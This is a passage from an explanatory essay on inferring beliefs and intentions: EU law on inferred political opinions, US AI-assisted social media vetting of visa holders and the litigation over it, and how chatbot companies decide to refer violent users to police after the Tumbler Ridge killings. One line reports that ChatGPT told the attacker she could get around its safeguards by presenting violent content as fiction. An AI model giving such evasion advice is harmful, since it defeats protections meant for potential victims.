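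The treaty primarily binds governments, which weakens the objection about everyday guesses. It is harder to settle whether the fear of having one's beliefs inferred amounts to coercion, which Article 18 forbids. It is difficult to see how one official's guess about one person could coerce anyone. But if a government routinely estimates the opinions of a whole population, people may start to avoid books and websites that could change their minds. That would affect how they form beliefs even if the government never punished anybody.

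Punishing someone for a political view that a machine wrongly inferred is still punishing them for a belief, even though the inference did not reveal what they think. Refugee law applies the same principle by protecting people who face persecution for opinions that their persecutors wrongly attribute to them.

### Inferred opinions in EU data protection law

The European Union regulates the inference itself. Article 9 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs and certain other traits, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The text does not specify whether this includes data from which a trait must be inferred.

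In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice held that data from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait receive the same protection as data that reveal it directly. The head of a publicly funded environmental body in Lithuania had refused to file a legally required declaration of his private interests. An ethics commission would have published much of it online, including his partner's name, which the court observed can indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation. The reasoning applies equally to political opinions, which are on the same list of sensitive traits, though the case was not about politics.

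The court extended the rule in 2023, holding in a case about Meta that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. It extended the rule again in 2024, holding that an order for medicine is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. Article 9 therefore seems to cover a language model's estimate of someone's party, even though such estimates are uncertain and often wrong. There is an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", but posting a comment about a Tesla does not make the poster's party allegiance public.

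Such a broad rule is hard to apply. If comments about cars and religion can reveal politics, almost any large collection of posts is sensitive, and a forum might need explicit consent just to store them. The court has not said how strong the link between a post and an opinion must be. This difficulty is the best argument for a narrower rule, and the European Commission considered one in November 2025.

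A draft of the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law, would have kept the special protection only for data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025). Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives the example that a statement such as "I support the EPP", the main centre-right party in the European Parliament, would have stayed protected, but a record of visits to political websites would not. The draft would have made the law clearer by removing protection from people who had chosen not to state their views.

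The Commission dropped the change from its final proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of EU data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to another part of the package, a new exception that would let sensitive data stay in AI systems where removing it would take disproportionate effort. It argues that the exception would weaken protection for both stated and inferred traits.

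The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. Until the law changes, the 2022 judgment stands, and a company that infers Europeans' politics from their posts needs an exception under Article 9. The AI Act separately bans deducing political opinions, but only from biometric data, such as faces.

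The GDPR's limits on inferring political views are hard to enforce. They do not apply to purely personal activities, so a neighbour may ask a chatbot about someone's politics. An employer needs a legal basis to do this, but a job applicant would rarely find out if the employer had asked without one. In the tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, neither OpenAI model ever refused to look someone up.

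## US monitoring of visa holders' opinions

The US government uses AI to look for unwelcome opinions among foreigners it has already admitted. In March 2025, Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* revealed the program, which officials called "Catch and Revoke". The program included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts, mainly for signs of sympathy with Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. A senior State Department official said a post that appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa.

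Officials also checked 100,000 people in a student database for arrests and suspensions, and complained that the previous administration had revoked no visas over them. This part of the effort relied on recorded events, so it didn't require inferring beliefs such as sympathy with Hamas.

Much of the public evidence about the method comes from officials' testimony at a trial in Massachusetts in July 2025. The United Automobile Workers (UAW) draws on this testimony in its *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026). The union, which has about 120,000 members in higher education, is suing the government over the monitoring with two other unions. The Department of Homeland Security formed a "Tiger Team" of analysts and initially gave it thousands of names. The analysts searched social media and other public sources, wrote reports on individuals and sent some of these to the State Department. Officials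 there could revoke a person's visa or find that the person's presence might seriously harm foreign policy. Either decision allowed immigration agents to arrest the person and start deportation. In their report on Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown University researcher whom agents arrested outside his home, the analysts concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content".

AI may have played little part in the best-known cases. According to The Intercept's *Unions Sue to Stop AI Surveillance*, the Tiger Team drew on Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of pro-Palestinian activists. Government lawyers state in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026) that no surveillance technology or screening programme identified the three green card holders whose cases the unions describe.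 Software may have helped analysts read about people whose names they already had.

### From students to other visa holders

The government extended its social media checks step by step:

| Date | Who became subject to checks |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Some applicants for student and exchange visas, including people who had held one during the 2023–24 campus protests |
| May 2025 | Visa applicants travelling to Harvard University |
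| June 2025 | All applicants for student and exchange visas, who must make their accounts public |
| August 2025 | All applicants for discretionary immigration benefits, such as green cards |
| December 2025 | Applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas and their families |
| March 2026 | Applicants in further visa categories |

Many of these applicants already live in the United States. A student whose entry visa has expired may stay, but needs a new one to return from a trip abroad.

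It is less clear how closely the government watches people who are not applying for anything. In August 2025 the State Department said that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting", and the Associated Press reported that this included their social media. Government lawyers say the Associated Press was wrong, because the department was still extending social media checks to H-1B applicants in December. That argument is not conclusive, because checking applicants is different from monitoring people who already hold visas.

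The agencies have bought software that could do such monitoring. Fivecast says its ONYX software can "track shifts in sentiment and emotion" in a person's posts, and Tangles can analyse sentiment and put accounts on a watch list. UAW and the other unions argue that the government must be using tools like these, since nobody could read millions of accounts by hand. The contracts show that the agencies have the tools, but not that they use them to judge visa holders' opinions. Some of the work is small enough to do without AI. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on green cards and citizenship, reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 50 per working day.

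### What the 300,000 revocations include

On 20 October 2026 the State Department announced that it had revoked more than 300,000 visas since January 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US visa revocations top 300,000 as pro-Palestinian protestors draw scrutiny*. This total includes revocations on all grounds. When the total was 250,000, an official cited crime, fraud, breaches of visa terms, calls for violence and threats to national security as grounds, according to the New York Post's *State Department has revoked over 250K visas in mass immigration vetting crackdown* (2026). The department has not said how many people lost their visas over something they posted, or how often AI flagged them to officials.

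Visa revocations have accelerated recently, but this does not prove that the software is finding more suspect opinions. EconoTimes' *State Department Says Visa Revocations Since Trump's Return Top 300,000* (2026) gives earlier totals of 100,000 on 12 January 2026 and 175,000 on 10 August, which imply about 360 revocations a day between those dates and about 1,760 a day after that. Over the summer, the administration was also preparing to revoke up to 200,000 business and tourist visas held by people who had applied for asylum. If it has begun, those revocations alone could explain much of the increase.

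### From a post to a belief to a threat

An official who revokes a visa over a post has to judge what the writer meant, what belief the post reflects and whether that belief makes the writer dangerous, and can be wrong about any of these.

The first can fail because of irony. In 2012 border agents turned back an Irish traveller who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", slang for partying, and dig up Marilyn Monroe's grave. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions in court, recounts the case and warns that such mistakes are more likely when posts are in other languages. Quotation can cause similar mistakes, because someone who shares a Hamas statement may be reporting it, mocking it or agreeing with it, and the shared text is the same in all three cases.

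Even if officials understand a post correctly, they may attribute the wrong belief to its writer. John Armstrong, the senior official in the State Department's consular bureau, testified that calling Israel an "apartheid state", sharply criticising its actions in Gaza or calling for an arms embargo could count as support for terrorism. A pacifist, an Israeli opposition voter and a Hamas supporter could all make such statements, so it is hard to tell from them which of the three is writing. Armstrong could not remember any concrete guidance on what his staff should treat as antisemitism.

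Software can also flag mostly the wrong people when the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the roughly 1.5 million foreign students has publicly endorsed a terrorist attack, and that a program catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag about 76,000 students, of whom 1,350, or about one in 56, would have endorsed an attack. Someone would have to read the posts of all 76,000 to find them.

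A post seldom contains the evidence needed to show that its author's beliefs make them a threat. Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper about the university's response to the war in Gaza. Stuart Wilson, a senior State Department official, worried that she might be punished although there was no evidence of antisemitism or support for terrorist organisations. Human review had identified the weakness in the case, but the department still revoked her visa, and agents arrested her. An immigration judge later ended her deportation case because the government had not proved it had grounds to remove her.

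Hiding one's views can also count against a visa applicant. The instructions for Harvard told consular officers to consider whether a private account, or having no online presence at all, suggested "evasiveness". Under this rule, an applicant who posts nothing because they dislike social media may seem to be hiding something.

In some cases the government revoked visas over opinions that people had expressed openly, so it had no hidden belief to infer. In October 2025 the State Department revoked the visas of six people over comments about the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative commentator, and published examples of what they had written. A more accurate program would not have helped them keep their visas.

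### The case for checking posts

Officials have defended the checks. One told Axios that it would be "negligent" for a department that takes national security seriously to ignore public information about visa applicants. Tommy Pigott, a State Department spokesman, told The Intercept that the United States has no obligation to admit foreigners who commit "anti-American, pro-terrorist, and antisemitic hate" or incite violence. The effort also helps carry out the president's order on antisemitism, which cites a wave of discrimination, vandalism and violence, especially in schools and on campuses.

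A country may reasonably refuse a visitor who urges people to kill civilians, and reading a public post is less intrusive than tapping a phone. A consular officer has only a short interview to assess a stranger, so an applicant's posts may be among the best evidence. Government lawyers add that the March 2025 instructions treat a post mainly as a reason to ask more questions. The instructions also forbid officers to revoke a visa on suspicion alone.

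That protection has a gap, because the State Department's manual lets the department itself revoke a visa when it merely suspects that the holder is ineligible. The checks also cover much more than calls for violence. A cable of June 2025 encouraged officers to consider refusing applicants who showed signs of "political activism", even if the law did not otherwise exclude them. In March 2026 USCIS gave its officers examples of posts that should weigh heavily against a green card, including one that read "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine". EFF notes that the government's own assessment of an earlier programme for checking posts did not find it effective at identifying security threats.

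### What union members say they changed

UAW and the other two unions in the lawsuit, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), surveyed their members to measure the monitoring's chilling effect on lawful speech. They described the programme as monitoring of noncitizens' social media for certain views, and asked members whether they had heard of it. They asked no further questions of members who had not.

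| Union | Responded | Already knew of the monitoring | Changed their social media activity because of it | Noncitizens who did so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | more than 1,000 | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) |
| CWA | 223 | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| AFT | 1,655 | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |

The most common change was holding back a post, which 691 people across the three unions had done at least once. Deleting an account was less common, at 227 people, and some had done both. People most often withheld criticism of the Trump administration, followed by criticism of Israel or support for Palestinians. Nearly all the noncitizens who had changed their behaviour said they feared immigration officials would target them personally.

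Members' accounts suggest that the caution spreads to related subjects. One student stopped posting about abortion and healthcare as well as Gaza. Another stopped promoting fundraisers for Doctors Without Borders. A green card holder who teaches at a university dropped Palestine from the curriculum, afraid that a lecture might end up online. One union member decided not to report unpaid wages, according to an EFF press release.

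These surveys cannot show how common such behaviour is among all visa holders. UAW has nearly a million active and retired members and AFT has 1.8 million, so roughly one member in 1,000 responded. Frightened or angry people may have been more willing to take part, although the most frightened may have avoided a survey about their politics. The unions were also gathering evidence for a lawsuit, and the question described the monitoring in terms that many members would find alarming. The percentages are also higher because they exclude people who had not heard of the monitoring. Of all AFT respondents, 20 per cent reported a change.

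Across the three unions, 264 of 320 noncitizens, or 83 per cent, said they had changed their behaviour. Self-selection could have inflated this share. If those people were five times as likely to respond as noncitizens who had changed nothing, the true share among noncitizen members who knew of the monitoring would still be 49 per cent.

The difference between groups is harder to dismiss. Among the other respondents, nearly all of them presumably citizens, 37 per cent reported a change, less than half the rate among noncitizens. The wording and the unions' politics can't easily explain this gap, because everyone read the same description and belonged to the same unions. The obvious explanation is that noncitizens have more to fear from the monitoring.

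More than half of the UAW members who changed their behaviour were citizens, and government lawyers argue that these people must have misunderstood a programme that does not apply to them. Some may have, but many respondents said they were protecting other people. Of the 453 UAW members who cited fear of immigration scrutiny, 275 were worried about international students they knew. Some members, especially citizens, said the monitoring had prompted them to take a larger part in union activities.

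### Studies that measure behaviour

People do not always know or admit why they have stopped posting, so some researchers study records of their behaviour. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism. He compared monthly page views before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

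Unlike the union surveys, page views do not depend on people volunteering to be counted or explaining their motives. But events in the news can change what people look up, and the data do not show who stopped reading. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that, after the revelations, people also made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. The agreement between the two kinds of data makes coincidence less likely, although both studies depend on the same event.

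Arresting critics does not always silence others. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel examined tweets and Google searches around the imprisonment of well-known Saudis. The prisoners mostly stopped criticising the government after their release, but their followers did not, and some became more critical. This fits the union members who became more active. Visa holders may react differently, because they can lose their home and their degree through an administrative decision, which is much easier to reach than a criminal conviction.

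In his more recent *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), Penney argues that people who feel watched not only go silent but also conform, saying and doing what they think others expect. In a small example from the UAW survey, 27 people had made a private account public because of the monitoring, most of them for fear of trouble if they didn't. Of those 27, 26 had also taken steps to restrict who could see what they said, so an official looking at such an account would see an open profile and few opinions.

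A better test of the current programme would track posts by visa holders and comparable citizens, starting before March 2025. If only visa holders posted less after that, it would be strong evidence of a chilling effect. But people rarely state their immigration status on their accounts, and researchers who start collecting posts now will miss those already deleted. The surveys do cover this programme and this group specifically, and the behavioural studies show that such self-reports are plausible.

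### Why fear alone is rarely enough in court

Evidence that people are afraid to speak doesn't by itself let them sue. US federal courts may decide only actual disputes, so plaintiffs must have "standing". They must show that an injury has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to political surveillance in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). The US Army had been collecting information on civilians' political activities, and some of those civilians said this discouraged them from speaking. The court held, by five votes to four, that a "subjective chill" was not enough without present harm or a specific threat of future harm. The plaintiffs objected to the system's existence, but the Army had not ordered them to do anything or threatened to punish them.

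*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made the test for standing stricter. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that allowed the government to intercept foreigners' communications. They expected it to capture their own calls to contacts abroad, and some were paying for flights to talk in person instead. The court, again by five to four, held that the harm had to be "certainly impending". The harm they feared would happen only if the government targeted their contacts, used this law to do it, got a court's approval, succeeded in intercepting communications, and caught a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. If each step were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five would be 33 per cent. The court also held that the plaintiffs could not rely on the cost of their flights, because people could then create standing by spending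 money on precautions.

Judges have practical reasons for this caution. If fear were enough to sue, anyone who disliked a surveillance programme could ask a court to supervise it, and judges cannot easily tell sincere fear from political objection. But the rule is hardest on people who are watched in secret, because they cannot prove that they are being watched. The *Clapper* decision came in February 2013, a little over three months before Snowden's revelations. Snowden leaked an order for a phone company's records, and in 2015 the federal appeals court in New York allowed one of the company's customers, the American Civil Liberties Union, to sue over the collection of those records.

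Courts accept fear as an injury when a credible threat of enforcement makes it reasonable, so someone who plans to say something that a rule arguably forbids may sue before saying it. The question for visa holders is whether the government has only watched them, as in *Laird*, or has also threatened them. USCIS posted in April 2025 that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its social media vetting "never stops". The revocations over the Kirk comments made that warning more credible.

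Two organisations that work with documentary filmmakers challenged a 2019 rule that makes visa applicants list their social media accounts. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Doc Society v. Pompeo*, in 2023 because Congress and the president have wide discretion over immigration. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that an appeals court then ruled that the organisations lacked standing, since they had not shown that winning would remedy the harm they claimed. Foreigners already living in the United States are in a stronger legal position, because the Supreme Court recognised in 1945 that foreign residents have freedom of speech.

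### The rulings in Massachusetts and California

Two judges have since ruled against the government's treatment of foreign critics. The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association brought the Massachusetts case. In September 2025, after the trial at which Armstrong and others testified, Judge William Young held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He found that the secretaries of state and homeland security had singled out a few pro-Palestinian foreigners to frighten the rest into silence, rather than trying to deport them all. On that finding, a small number of arrests could do harm well beyond the people arrested.

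Young's remedy, in January 2026, was much narrower than his findings. It protects members of the two associations, but most visa holders belong to neither. If the government changes a member's immigration status, a court will generally presume the change was retaliation for speech unless the government proves otherwise.

On 28 August 2026 Judge Noel Wise in San Jose, California, ruled that the provisions the government had used to cancel students' visas and start deporting them over pro-Palestinian advocacy were unconstitutional (Raymond, 2026, *Judge deals blow to Trump moves to deport pro-Palestinian activists*). The plaintiffs included Stanford University's student newspaper, which said that foreign writers had turned down assignments because they feared for their visas. Wise had earlier refused to dismiss the case for lack of standing, the only ground the government gave.

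Wise wrote that the country's democracy is weaker when people "must self-censor and 'behave'" or face retaliation. The word "behave" probably refers to a remark by Donald Trump, who told donors in May 2024 that he would expel foreign students who protested. "As soon as they hear that, they're going to behave," he said.

Higher courts could still limit both rulings, and appeals courts disagree about which cases district judges may hear. Congress has sent most challenges to deportation to the immigration courts, with an appeal afterwards. In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that this prevented Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate, from fighting his detention and deportation in an ordinary district court. The appeals court in New York had allowed similar challenges to detention by Öztürk and Mohsen Mahdawi, another Columbia student. If the Philadelphia court's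 view prevails, people may have to wait until their deportation case ends before an ordinary court considers their right to speak. The wait can last months, and others can draw conclusions from the arrest in the meantime.

### The unions' lawsuit

The unions are challenging the monitoring itself, not the arrests and revocations that follow from it. They filed their suit in Manhattan on 16 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders' Online Speech* (2025), and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists Alvin Hellerstein as the assigned judge. They want him to order the government to stop monitoring people for their views and to delete the records it has already made.

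On 27 March 2026 the government asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argue that the unions have combined separate actions by several agencies into a single "program" that does not exist. They say each plaintiff must connect a specific agency's action to a specific injury, which survey totals cannot do. The unions had described 23 anonymous members, but the lawyers say only two had applications pending. Both held green cards, and the unions had given no example of USCIS refusing anyone because of a post.

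If only people with a pending application can sue, the people most frightened by the monitoring are the least likely to qualify. Several of those members say they have avoided applying for anything, or have stayed in the country to avoid needing a new visa, because they fear how officials will interpret their posts.

In their April 2026 reply, the unions listed injuries to their members besides fear, including the demand to open private accounts and the loss of speech that members have a right to hear (UAW, 2026). The last claim concerns colleagues who would have listened rather than the person who falls silent. The following month, the unions told the judge that a recent Supreme Court ruling supported their standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*.

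On 14 May 2026 the plaintiffs updated their complaint to include the new USCIS guidance on green cards and a member who had published an article supporting Palestinians and was now afraid to apply for a green card. The guidance helps their case because it connects specific kinds of posts to a specific penalty. The same day, the government defended its request for dismissal in the *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Hellerstein had apparently not ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

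## Chatbot companies judging whether users intend violence

Chatbot companies look for intentions rather than opinions, in conversations that users may think are private. The strongest argument for doing so is the killings in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and finally herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that about two dozen other people were injured. About eight months before the attack, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over violent content but had not told the police.

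### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", a phrase quoted in one lawsuit. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police, after chats over several days described scenarios of gun violence. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* summarises that report. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

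The Republic reported that OpenAI's threshold for going to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI says it saw no credible or imminent planning, so it only banned Van Rootselaar's account. She opened another, which the company says it discovered after her name became public.

In thirty complaints filed in San Francisco on 2 September 2026, the victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's public relations and policy team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part. If the complaints are right, the investigators inferred the danger correctly, whereas on OpenAI's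 account the company's standard excluded someone who went on to kill eight people.

### From a conversation to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company scans conversations using classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models. The software also looks for patterns across messages because, according to the company, some risks appear only over a long conversation or several separate ones.

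Trained staff then read what the software has flagged, together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban, but the company mentions no way to contest a referral to the police.

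A dangerous user reaches the police only if every stage works:

chance of a referral = chance that software flags the user × chance that a reviewer passes the case on × chance that investigators refer it

If these chances were 90, 80 and 70 per cent, OpenAI would report only about half of the dangerous users. OpenAI says that its software and reviewers both flagged Van Rootselaar's first account, but that it then decided against referral. A lower referral threshold would have led to a referral in that case, but it would not help with users whom the software never flags.

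### What changed in the standard

Two weeks after the attack, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had loosened its criteria because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a means or a time (O'Leary, 2026). Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

The published wording has barely changed, since OpenAI used "imminent and credible" both before and after. The company now interprets the phrase more broadly, but outsiders cannot check this. O'Leary said OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. She did not say whether anyone had applied the new criteria to accounts already banned.

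Imminence is an awkward test for this case because an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. The reviewers may have applied the test correctly when a different test was needed. The imminence test may come partly from US law, which lets communications providers voluntarily give messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Whether that law covers chatbot conversations is unsettled.

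Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, seems to have disclosed less about its standard. The company reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, including one in which a San Francisco user allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic had published no threshold for either referral.

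### What governments asked for

OpenAI met British Columbia officials the day after the shooting, in a meeting arranged beforehand, and did not mention the account. It asked the province for an RCMP contact a day later, according to SeekYourSounds. Federal ministers met the company on 24 February and asked for a direct line between OpenAI and Canadian police, which O'Leary agreed to set up. She also promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to review the detection software's thresholds periodically. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* reports that these commitments were voluntary and that ministers described the meeting as "disappointing".

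Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police about conversations it had flagged.

According to AI Law Wiki (2026), chatbot companies have no clear legal obligation to report planned violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only "the same people who make money from it" examine the safety systems. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats.

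### The argument for telling the police

By the time OpenAI considered a referral to police, software had scanned the conversations and employees had read them. Staying silent could not undo that intrusion and only kept the information from police, who were best placed to use it because they can check whether someone owns a gun or has threatened anyone before, which a chatbot company usually can't do.

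The evidence was also more direct than in most attempts to infer a hidden state. A face-reading program has to infer a lie from something like eyelid movements, whereas a chatbot user may describe the violence in words. OpenAI had already judged the conversations serious enough to ban the user. A ban stops the company's product from helping with an attack, but it does not protect the potential victims. It can even make the danger harder to detect, because the company can no longer monitor the user unless it recognises their next account.

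Above all, the two possible mistakes are very unequal. An unnecessary police visit is frightening, but a missed attack can kill many people. Suppose *p* is the probability that a user will attack if nobody intervenes, *B* is the harm that a referral would prevent in that case, and *C* is the harm it does to a user who would not have attacked. A referral does more good than harm on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means:

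*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and a referral has a one in four chance of preventing it, then *B* is 250 times *C*. The company should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1 in 251, or about 0.4 per cent. On these assumptions, requiring strong evidence of an imminent attack is much too strict.

By the same calculation, police would visit 250 users just above that threshold who would never have attacked anyone for each one who would have. The result depends on unknown numbers, especially how often a visit prevents an attack. Nobody can be sure that a report in June 2025 would have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has not disclosed how many other accounts looked just as alarming that summer but led to no violence.

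### Fiction, anger and requests for help

People who don't intend violence may use the same words as a person planning an attack. They include novelists writing murder scenes, angry people who say they could kill their boss, and people who tell a chatbot about their violent thoughts because the thoughts frighten them and they want them to stop. If a company lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police, it will report more of these people.

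Users can also disguise violent intent as fiction. Mother Jones, a US magazine, reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar she could get around its safeguards by presenting violent content as fiction, according to the Brandon Sun's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). A company that believes every user who says they are writing a story will miss people like her, but ignoring that explanation will lead it to investigate writers.

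OpenAI has defended its restraint by saying that it can be distressing when police turn up at a user's home, but the harm at stake can be worse than distress. In June 2026 police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported his messages to the FBI, which alerted Brazil. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that over almost two months he had written about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking others and ending his own life. He claimed to have offered someone money to kill both him and the boy. Police found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances at his property, and the head of the cybercrime unit said the search had corroborated everything OpenAI supplied.

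The farmer spent 54 days in custody. In mid-September he still faced no charges, but he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a machine and took no steps to carry out a plan, which Brazilian law normally requires for a crime. The lawyer also objects that investigators received the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The replies could matter because a threat that a chatbot prompted may mean something different from one a user volunteers.

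Other arrests have had clearer outcomes. A former financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded the places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. This case would probably have met even the stricter standard, because it involved a named target and a deadline.

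In April 2026, French tactical police in Strasbourg arrested a man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted the French authorities, but how it learned of the exchange is unclear. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and the authorities committed him to hospital against his will, Particle.news reports. He may well have needed help, but sending an armed unit was a dangerous way to provide it.

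The threshold formula also leaves out users whom the company never refers to the police. If users learn that a confession may bring the police, some will stop confessing, much as noncitizens in the union surveys stopped posting. A person with violent thoughts might then miss a conversation that could have calmed them, and the company would get no warning.

Responses short of a police visit ease the conflict. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with users who seem fixated on violence, and that it might pause their accounts after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These steps harm a nonviolent user much less than an arrest would, but they also do less to stop a determined attacker.

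### What the companies have counted

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The company has not published how many conversations its software flags for violence, how many of those its staff read, or how often the software or the staff are wrong. Its first safety report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, but the company has not committed to including particular statistics.

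OpenAI reported few people for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but attackers are also rare, so most of those it reported could still have been harmless.

OpenAI publishes exact figures where the law requires it to report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026. US companies must report child sexual abuse material that they find. Software can recognise known images by comparing files, but it cannot identify intentions that way. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts over the same six months, but its grounds for a ban include using Claude from an unsupported region, so the total is a poor measure of violence.

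Even a company that wanted to publish error rates would struggle to calculate them. If police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user may never have planned one. OpenAI says its referrals are "disrupting violent plots", and one of the two news reports it cites in support is about the Brazilian farmer, whose intentions are still in dispute. Missed attackers are easier to find, because a company can search its records for their names after an attack. If it learns only from those cases, it will keep lowering its threshold for referring users to police.

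### The therapist's duty to warn

Courts have faced a similar problem with psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

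In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger, or should have by the standards of the profession. It may require warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court accepted that therapists cannot predict violence reliably, but considered some unnecessary warnings acceptable for the sake of saving lives. This is essentially the argument for a low referral threshold. The ruling matters to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits because they are also in California.

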